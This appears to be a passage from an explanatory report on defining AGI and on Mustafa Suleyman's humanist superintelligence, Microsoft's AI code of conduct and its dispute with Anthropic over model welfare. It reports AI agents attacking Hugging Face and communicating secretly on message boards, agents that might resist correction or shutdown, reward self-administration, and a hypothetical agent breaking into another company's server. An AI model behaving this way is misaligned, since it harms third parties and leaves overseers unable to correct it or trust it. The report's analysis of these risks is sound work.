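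Eight years later Hutter helped make the objection much stronger. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that unlucky or hostile choices of machine can cause very bad behaviour even in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical perfect agent, which by construction has the highest possible universal intelligence. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their proofs allow for perverse machines that nobody would choose, so they don't show that the measure would vary much between sensible machines. But they do show that the mathematics alone can't provide an objective scale.

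The practical reply is to pick one machine, publish the choice and use it for every agent. The scores would depend on that choice, as exam results depend on the syllabus, but researchers could at least compare them.

#### A quantity that nobody can compute

K is also awkward because no program can calculate it for every case. Confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling whether they will eventually stop.

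Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities. Nobody can check for every regularity, but statisticians test for many and find the definition useful. Similarly, researchers could estimate an agent's intelligence from a large sample of environments. They could also replace K with a computable measure that accounts for a program's running time.

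Legg and Veness tried the sampling approach in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), one of the earliest papers with DeepMind's name on it. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, used them as environments and averaged the agents' scores. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so they got the weights without calculating K. More sophisticated learning programs generally scored higher than simple ones, as Legg and Veness had hoped. They also dealt with environments that reward every action by treating rewards and penalties symmetrically. On any reference machine that does this, an agent that acts at random gets the same neutral score, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes as a natural choice.

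#### Too much credit for easy environments

Critics have also questioned the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest determine almost the whole score. In the three-environment example, the first has 76% of the total weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

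The weighting makes sense for weak agents, because a program that misses elementary patterns isn't general, however good it is at chess. The weighting is less helpful for comparing strong agents. If two systems had both mastered everything simple, their scores would differ only in the last few decimal places, even if one could run a laboratory and the other couldn't.

### People as the yardstick

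Nobody could use universal intelligence to judge whether a machine had reached human level, because nobody knew how a human would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that a human's score might be lower than people would expect, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. At the time they saw this as a reason to avoid tests made for people. They objected that a machine made up of programs for answering IQ questions could be nearly useless at anything else.

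By 2023 Legg had accepted human performance as a standard for measuring AI. That year he and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. The change makes sense because in 2007 Legg wanted a scale for comparing algorithms, but by 2023 governments and employers wanted to know how machines compared with people.

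| Level | Performance | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
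| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

The scheme compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. A translation program at level 2 has to match an average translator, which is much harder than beating a random adult who doesn't speak the language. A general system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but can do much better or worse on some. The scheme leaves out physical work.

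The levels also gave the lab's safety researchers a specific level of capability to plan for. Their April 2025 paper deals with systems at level 4. A company that prepared only for a system as capable as an average worker would be unprepared for the dangers of one that could outdo nearly every virologist or hacker.

### Minimal and full AGI

"Most tasks" leaves room for a system that does brilliant work but fails at something a child can do. Legg later addressed this on the December podcast by defining minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He chose this threshold because a system below it would still fail at something we expect of people, while many people would not meet a much higher one. According to Google DeepMind, he said that existing systems already showed "a lot more than sparks" of AGI.

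Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including what only the most exceptional people have managed, such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony. This definition is close to what Hassabis means by AGI. Superintelligence would go beyond full AGI.

Legg proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. First, examiners would give the system a large collection of cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and failing any of them would mean it was not AGI. If it passed, a team of experts would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary task it couldn't do. They could examine its inner workings and try anything they liked. If they found nothing, Legg would accept that the system had minimal AGI for all practical purposes.

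The second stage is the best part of the proposal, because a company can't easily prepare for hostile examiners who choose the questions afterwards. The result would still depend on the examiners' skill and how much time they had. People would also argue about what counts as typical, since most adults can plan a family holiday on a budget but far fewer could do it in a country whose language they don't speak. For full AGI, the examiners would need to look for the best human achievements in every field, perhaps with tasks like Hassabis's Einstein test.

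### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published a more detailed framework in March 2026, with Legg as the last of its thirteen authors. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others.

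Examiners would test each faculty with varied tasks the system had not seen before, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The examiners would then calculate the percentage of those people the system beat on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten scores, rather than the single number Legg and Hutter wanted in 2007, so a very high score for reasoning can't hide a low one for learning.

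Burnell and colleagues say a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real-world settings. This standard is demanding, since far fewer than half of people would meet it. Only one person in 1,024 would if the faculties were unrelated, though the real share is higher because they are related. But the standard is too lenient for minimal AGI in another way, because a system could score well on perception overall and still be unable to count the objects in a picture. Legg's hostile examiners would look for that kind of gap.

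A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, but this would not establish full AGI. One adult in a hundred is above that level on any given faculty, and full AGI has to match people whose achievements are far rarer. Under the framework, such a result would need further scrutiny.

If a model can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its tools, and let human participants use the same tools. They found that existing benchmarks had large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that many good benchmarks were public, so models might already have seen the answers. The lab was working with academics on new tests.

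The framework measures what a system can do, not what it will tend to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. Legg and Hutter's formula had the same limitation, since it takes the agent's goal for granted. They noted in 2007 that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, and compared this to taking drugs. A system can score high on either measure and still behave very badly, so a lab can use these measurements to judge when it needs strong safeguards but not whether it has them.

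### Even odds by 2028

Legg's forecast is older than DeepMind. In a blog post at the end of 2009, he wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but his average was 2028 because he gave some weight to much later dates. His 90% range was 2018 to 2036. He first clearly stated even odds in a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, giving a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

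He was far less certain about the danger. In that interview, he said the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg repeated the 50% figure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. In December 2025 he applied it to minimal AGI and expected full AGI some years later, probably within a decade. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技.

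Legg must have changed his mind since 2011 to still give AGI a 50% chance by 2028. A forecaster should lower that figure as the years pass without AGI, unless something else raises it. If the probability Legg gave in 2011 for the years between 2018 and 2028 is spread evenly, about 41 of the 50 percentage points were for dates that had passed by September 2026. Dividing the remaining 9 by the 59 points for all future dates gives a chance of about 15%. Legg must have found the progress of recent years very encouraging to be at 50% now.

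The event Legg predicts may also have become easier to achieve. "Human-level" was vague in 2011, and some people would have taken it to include excellent scientific work, which minimal AGI explicitly does not include. Hassabis's definition is closer to full AGI, so his estimate of around 2030 is bolder than it looks beside Legg's.

Other forecasts show how much the definition matters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it, which makes the prediction hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median date of 2050. Its definition requires AGI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. That is a far higher bar than minimal AGI, though the panel may also have been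 more sceptical. The panel answered in April and May, before the year's biggest results in mathematics.

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Todd also found that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Legg works for such a company, but he settled on 2028 before it had anything to sell, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for his date.

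### Theorems and office work in late 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia cited Astra when he said that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, using OpenAI's own definition of AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He thought Astra could not do that yet, though he found some of its abilities impressive.

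Since then AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that no human had proved since it was posed in 1859. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among the results of ten days in November, along with proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems. A 16-year-old student was solving conjectures in combinatorics with AI on her laptop.

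This makes little difference to minimal AGI. Hardly anyone can prove a major theorem, so an AI gets no extra credit for it in Legg's test, which looks for failures. The institute acknowledged in its launch essay that some basic ones remained. Learning is one likely weakness, which Hassabis was describing when he spoke of a "goldfish brain". Suppose a client tells an office assistant on Monday to send invoices in a new format. A person will still know this on Thursday, while a model may need someone to store the instruction and supply it again. Engineers can work around this with files and notes, and if those methods become reliable enough, Legg should count them, since DeepMind's framework tests the whole system. At present, such gaps are enough to keep AI below Legg's threshold.

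The proof matters much more for full AGI, which requires the highest human achievements. It shows that machines can already exceed the best human performance in at least one demanding field. But according to VentureBeat, people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. Full AGI would also require those cognitive abilities.

Legg's definition describes when machines could stand in for people across the board. An employer can't replace an accountant with a system that is superb at tax law but forgets the client's instructions. Some people would say the definition is now too strict to be useful, and there is a good argument against using it as an alarm. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may change the world long before it can handle every ordinary task, and a government that waited for minimal AGI would prepare too late.

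Testing one system against one person may not last either. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the institute that Legg edits, suggests that AGI may emerge from societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model. Legg's tests could treat such a group as one system, but a thousand cooperating agents ought to beat one adult with a laptop, so a company might be a fairer comparison.

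## Mustafa Suleyman and humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman thinks the AI industry spends too much time debating what its systems can do and when they will reach the next milestone. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), the fullest statement of his current thinking, he asked what the technology was for and what limits it should have. He proposed AI that would far exceed human ability in chosen fields, such as medicine, but stay under human control. He published the essay at Microsoft, which had gained the right to build such systems nine days earlier.

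### From Inflection AI to Microsoft

Suleyman's first company after Google, Inflection AI, released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023. Inflection designed Pi for supportive conversation more than for office work. The company trained its own language models, so it had to compete with OpenAI and Google for chips and researchers. It raised $1.3bn in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, but it never made much money from Pi.

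In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. It did not buy Inflection, but reportedly paid it about $650m, mainly for a licence to its models. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal still counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, including the Copilot assistant and the Bing search engine. This was his second move from a start-up to a giant company with far more computing power.

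### The contract with OpenAI

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and built Copilot on OpenAI's models. In return for access to those models, Microsoft accepted limits on its own research. Fortune (2025) reports that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train.

The cap applied to computing power, which engineers measure by counting the arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (adjustable number) for each token of text the model reads, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. Under a cap, a company can train a large model on less text or a small one on more, but it can't keep increasing both, as labs had done to make most of their progress. Suleyman told Fortune that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's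 size.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new contract on 28 October 2025. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It kept its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that OpenAI might build after reaching AGI, and held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI did, a cap on the size of its models still applied, but the cap was well above the size of the leading models of the time.

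Under the old terms, OpenAI's board would have decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then have lost access to newer models. The new contract requires an independent panel of experts to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. DeepMind's founders had left open who would decide a similar question in their agreement with Google.

On 6 November, Suleyman announced the Microsoft AI (MAI) Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. Simonyan, by then the division's chief scientist, and other senior researchers turned their attention to it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

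### What the term means

Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". In the same essay, he describes AGI as the point at which AI can match humans at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it.

AGI describes only how much a system can do, while humanist superintelligence also describes what its makers allow it to do and for whom. Humanist superintelligence can also be narrower than AGI. A medical system might outperform every doctor and still fail Legg's test for minimal AGI because it couldn't do ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday.

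Suleyman is less consistent about how narrow humanist superintelligence should be. The essay says such systems "tend towards the domain specific". In a newspaper version, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote more firmly that developers must focus on domain-specific superintelligence. But his short statement for the team (2025) defines the idea as advanced AI that remains controllable, aligned and in service to humanity, and doesn't mention domains. Almost any AI company would accept that definition. The limit to particular fields distinguishes his proposal from other labs' plans, so his argument depends on how seriously Microsoft takes that limit.

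### His argument and its weak points

#### Unbounded autonomy is the danger

Suleyman begins with a system that can learn how to learn and so keeps improving. Its makers would have to contain it, by restricting what it can reach, and align it, by making it care enough about people not to harm them. Each improvement could undo this work, so they would have to keep doing it for as long as the system existed. Every other company and government with a similar system would have to do the same. Suleyman says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to this problem.

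A rough calculation shows why the repetition matters. Suppose a lab has a 99% chance of keeping control of each new version of its AI. Its chance of keeping control of 100 versions in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If ten labs each produce 100 versions, the chance that none of them ever fails is less than 1 in 20,000. This treats the versions as independent, whereas labs should get better by learning from small failures, though only from those they survive and notice.

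This is a good argument against building such a system before anyone knows how to control it, but it doesn't show that autonomy is the only serious danger. An obedient system with no plans of its own could still help someone design a pathogen. It could also give its owner a great deal of power, a concern that led DeepMind's founders to want independence from Google. A system meant to serve "humanity" would in practice take orders from Microsoft and its customers. Suleyman writes that he welcomes oversight, but the essay doesn't propose a body that could overrule Microsoft.

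#### Systems limited to a domain are easier to control

AlphaFold illustrates the kind of safety Suleyman has in mind. It cannot send an email or copy itself to another computer, however good it becomes at predicting protein structures.

His own example is less convincing. Suleyman presents Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses difficult medical cases, as a step towards a domain-specific medical superintelligence. But MAI-DxO is a program, not a medical model. It makes a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge one another and watch the cost. Microsoft's paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), reports that it did best with o3, a general-purpose model made by OpenAI.

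| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Practising doctors | 20% | about $3,000 |
| o3 alone | 79% | about $7,900 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, standard setting | 80% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | about $7,200 |

The panel saved a lot of money and raised accuracy by a few percentage points, but o3 alone already solved nearly four-fifths of the cases. Most of the medical skill came from a model that could also write software or draft a contract. Only the program around o3 restricted it to medicine, and anyone with access to o3 could use it without that program.

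Medicine may be hard to separate from the rest of human knowledge. A good diagnostician has to understand what patients say, read research, reason about statistics and plan several steps ahead, and a model that can do all this can do many other things. Coding is even harder to separate. A superhuman programmer would not really be a specialist, since, as Suleyman told Herrera, anyone who can write code can create all kinds of applications and systems.

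Suleyman could reply that limiting what the system is allowed to do is enough. A hospital could let it recommend a drug but not prescribe one, and could keep it off the open internet. He does call for "real restrictions on autonomy" as well as a focus on particular fields. Such restrictions are useful, but they work in much the same way on a general model as on a narrow one. They also make agents less useful to customers, who pay for them because they can finish work without asking permission at every step, so a company that sells agents will find reasons to relax the rules.

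Narrow systems may also perform worse than general ones. General language models have already overtaken many specialised programs for translation and summarising. If they did the same in medicine, a lab that kept to the original limits would be offering patients a worse system, and would need to show that the extra safety justified the missed diagnoses.

#### Limited systems can deliver most of the benefit

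Medicine is Suleyman's first priority. He set up DeepMind's health division ten years ago and says better diagnosis has been his passion for as long as he has worked in AI. He expects medical superintelligence within a few years, and his main evidence, MAI-DxO, is impressive.

Nori and colleagues used 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles for doctors. The system started with a short description of the patient, then had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before committing to a diagnosis. This is closer to a doctor's job than an exam question that supplies all the facts at once. The doctors averaged 20% on the same exercise, although Suleyman writes in his essay that doctors "max out" at about that level.

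The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. They had to work without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches, and most were generalists facing cases that a hospital would send to a specialist. The journal chooses its cases because they are unusual, so the test included no healthy people and few ordinary complaints. It therefore can't show whether the system would alarm people who only had a headache by suggesting a rare disease. These problems can't fully explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points, but only trials with patients can show how many lives the system might save.

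Hassabis gives Suleyman some support here, since he too thinks that specialised systems could cure diseases before anyone builds AGI.

The rest of Suleyman's list fits his own limits less well. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn and get things done, an idea that clearly comes from Pi. A companion that can help with anything in a person's life has to be very general, and it becomes more useful as it gains freedom to act. His other example is cheap clean energy, which he predicts before 2040. AI could help find better batteries and run grids more efficiently, but companies would still need permission, money and workers to build.

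He also mentions Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's hope that AI might raise global economic growth to 10% a year. A handful of specialist systems would be unlikely to achieve that. Growth that fast would probably require AI to do a large share of all work, which is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's promise that AI will support human jobs and not take them away.

#### Restraint and competition

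Suleyman admits less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem and says companies and governments will have to coordinate to solve it. This is the most serious difficulty for his proposal, because if all of humanity has to keep dangerous systems under control, as he argues, Microsoft can't remove the danger by choosing not to build one.

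He can still argue that Microsoft's example would help. If limited systems sold well, other companies would have less reason to build unlimited ones, and governments could point to the limited systems when writing rules. In December 2025 he also pledged to stop development if AI systems threatened humanity, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. The pledge would mean more if Microsoft had said in advance what would count as a threat and who would decide, because a company is most likely to dispute the evidence when a pause would cost it the most.

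### What Microsoft has built

Suleyman's job became narrower in 2026. In March Microsoft reorganised Copilot and promoted Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, to run it. Suleyman was moved to focus on building models. By August Ali Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team that Suleyman had announced as his own. Suleyman may have delegated the team to Farhadi, since Herrera still described him in September as in charge of model development. But he no longer ran the consumer products, including the assistant closest to his idea of a companion.

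At its 2026 Build conference, Microsoft announced seven new models for images, speech, code and reasoning. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* reports that they included MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Suleyman said Microsoft had trained it on "clean and commercially licensed data", a selling point for companies worried about copyright. The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises the models' latest versions.

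| Model | Purpose | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Complex reasoning | "Competitive" reasoning and top results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, at a medium price |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Writing code inside GitHub Copilot and VS Code | A lightweight model that can work as an agent |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Turning speech into text | Leading accuracy on FLEURS, a multilingual speech test, and in Artificial Analysis's ranking |
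| MAI-Image-2.6 | Making images | Best-in-class ratings from Arena, where people compare the output of different models, at a lower price |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Producing speech | Expressive speech with little delay |

These results suggest that Microsoft has become a serious developer of its own models. Its first large text model, MAI-1-preview, debuted at only 13th place in Arena's ranking in August 2025. Microsoft makes its strongest claims about transcription, images and coding. Its claims about general reasoning are more modest, and "competitive" there usually means close to the leaders.

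None of the five is much like the superintelligence in Suleyman's essay. The transcription and voice models are narrow and fairly safe, but building them didn't require a new philosophy. MAI-Thinking-1 is a general-purpose model, and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is an agent that writes software. Microsoft has good commercial reasons to build both, since it wants to become self-sufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that Suleyman said in June he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays Anthropic. To replace Anthropic's models, Microsoft will need models that can do everything its customers now use Claude for.

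### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026. The code is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts. Its overriding aim is that people keep meaningful control of AI.

Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) gives the code's main rules. A model must never resist correction or shutdown, and it must communicate in ways that people can understand. It must also count any breach of the code as a failure. For example, an agent asked to recover a company's lost file would fail if it did so by breaking into another company's server, even though it would have succeeded by an ordinary measure.

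The draft also forbids models from hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Its rules on misuse bar models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or generating violent or sexually explicit material.

Recent events explain many of these choices. Herrera reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and that swarms of agents communicated secretly on message boards. A rule requiring understandable communication would be directly relevant to such secret communication, if models followed it.

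Companies normally train a model on such a document by having it produce many answers, grading them against the rules and reinforcing the ones that comply. This gives the model a strong tendency to follow the rules. The main uncertainty is whether that tendency will hold in situations unlike the training, which nobody can guarantee. Suleyman's 2025 essay described a different kind of protection, which was to limit a system's domain. AlphaFold has no ability to resist shutdown, whereas a general agent may have that ability and must be trained not to use it. By writing the code, Microsoft has accepted the alignment problem that domain limits were supposed to make easier.

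The code has had no effect on Microsoft's models so far. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company had not begun training on the draft and wanted public comments first. It planned to revise the text in late 2026 and use it for models from 2027. Most companies offer no such consultation, though Microsoft will decide which comments to accept.

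The rules also leave out many of the models that Microsoft's customers use because, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, they apply to the models Microsoft makes but not to those it hosts for other developers. Microsoft could have made similar rules a condition of selling other companies' models through its cloud. That would have given the code much wider influence, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have refused, and Microsoft still depends on both.

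### Coordination between laboratories

When Suleyman presented the code, he called for disclosure to third parties. Such disclosure would address part of the collective action problem. A lab that knows its rivals are not secretly far ahead has less reason to cut corners, and governments can't react to a dangerous ability they don't know about.

Suleyman told Herrera that labs had discussed outside evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, agree on what evaluators working inside a company would do, set a starting date and settle the details with regulators. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to his company so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.

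Microsoft made no comparable promise in that interview. Suleyman declined to say whether the company would join a safety pact that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said was coming. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to Bishop, but that commits Microsoft to very little. The labs have a legal reason to be careful, since without the government's consent, competitors that agree to slow down may break American antitrust law. President Trump had just dismissed the disaster scenarios as exaggerated. But disclosing to an evaluator raises fewer legal problems than agreeing to slow down, and Microsoft could begin with its own models without waiting for anyone.

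Suleyman was also impatient with estimates of the chance of doom. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at more than 10%. Suleyman said this was "not really a helpful frame", although he shared the worry about losing control. He has a point that such a number doesn't help engineers choose what to build, but governments need some idea of the size of a risk before they decide how much to spend on reducing it.

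### The dispute with Anthropic over consciousness

Suleyman's concern with control led him to argue publicly with Anthropic. In 2025 he had warned about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning AI that persuades people it has feelings, whether or not it does. On 16 September 2026, two days after the code appeared, he published *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). Model welfare is the idea that an AI system might have interests that people should protect.

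In the essay, Suleyman states flatly that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He describes them as engines for completing sequences, "internally hollow" and built to follow instructions. He complains that Anthropic teaches its model Claude something else. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it wrote mainly for Claude to read and uses in training. The constitution says that Anthropic is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and that the question is live enough to justify caution.

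Suleyman thinks a system trained this way could come to act as if it were entitled to freedom and protection. If people then wanted to correct it or switch it off, its training would have given it a reason to object. He believes it may be impossible to control an AI that both is more capable than humanity and thinks it may be conscious.

He also argues that Claude's training makes its statements about its inner life unreliable as evidence. Claude learns from the constitution that its inner life is an open question, then tells users so in fluent first-person language, which they may take as a sign that it has one. Constantin reports that Suleyman calls the result "an epistemic hall of mirrors". Suleyman particularly dislikes the constitution's statement that Claude should feel free to refuse to help Anthropic as a "conscientious objector", a term people associate with refusing to fight in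 wars on moral grounds.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's constitution gives considerations for and against Claude being conscious. Claude behaves in some ways that people associate with consciousness, and there is some evidence that it can detect changes in its own internal states. But it differs enormously from every being known to be conscious, and it has no body like an animal's. It also learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so Anthropic, like Suleyman, does not treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence that it is conscious.

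They disagree about what to teach the model in the meantime. Anthropic says it could train Claude to confidently deny being a moral patient, but doesn't want to because the evidence doesn't support such confidence. The constitution also explains that Anthropic doesn't rely on obedience alone because a model trained only to conform could be more dangerous if it ever stopped conforming, since it might have no other values to fall back on.

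The disputed phrase about conscientious objectors allows Claude to refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but Claude must not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape or resist shutdown. Microsoft's code has the same rule about shutdown. Both companies want a model that people can switch off, but they disagree about whether moral uncertainty makes a model less likely to accept shutdown.

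Researchers could test part of that disagreement by training two otherwise identical models, one to treat its moral status as uncertain and the other to deny that it has any, and comparing how often each resists correction. The result might depend on how capable the models were, but it would be more informative than either company's intuition. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack shows that agents can get out of control without Anthropic's constitution, but not that the constitution is harmless.

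Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and also a customer that would like to stop paying it. Suleyman therefore has some commercial interest in making customers nervous about Claude, although Microsoft would lose money if Anthropic did badly. We can't judge whether he is right from either interest, and he held his views before Microsoft invested.

#### What might change his mind

Many readers took Suleyman to mean that a machine could never be conscious. He corrected this in a November post on X, described in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026). He wrote that he had seen no evidence that AIs were conscious or deserved welfare, but would change his position if such evidence appeared. He added that if conscious AI was possible, building it would be reckless and developers should not do it. He was still criticising Anthropic's approach on the Forward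 Future podcast around the start of December, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

The correction makes his position more reasonable and brings it closer to Anthropic's, because both now treat consciousness as a question that evidence could answer. But a company could still cause suffering on a very large scale if it ran millions of copies of a conscious system before anyone recognised that it was conscious. One early reader had already noticed this risk. A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, praised his 2025 essay as an honest attempt to think about the future but worried about its blanket claim that humans matter more than AI. The writer feared that Suleyman would dismiss all ethical concerns about digital minds, and mentioned factory farming as the kind of outcome to avoid.

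It is also hard to say what evidence would be enough. Suleyman doesn't want companies to train AIs to act as though they have feelings, and a model trained to deny having feelings would presumably deny them even if it had some. A model trained on Anthropic's constitution would express uncertainty either way. Researchers would have to look inside the network for processes that are sufficient for consciousness according to a good theory, and scientists have not yet agreed on such a theory even for animals.
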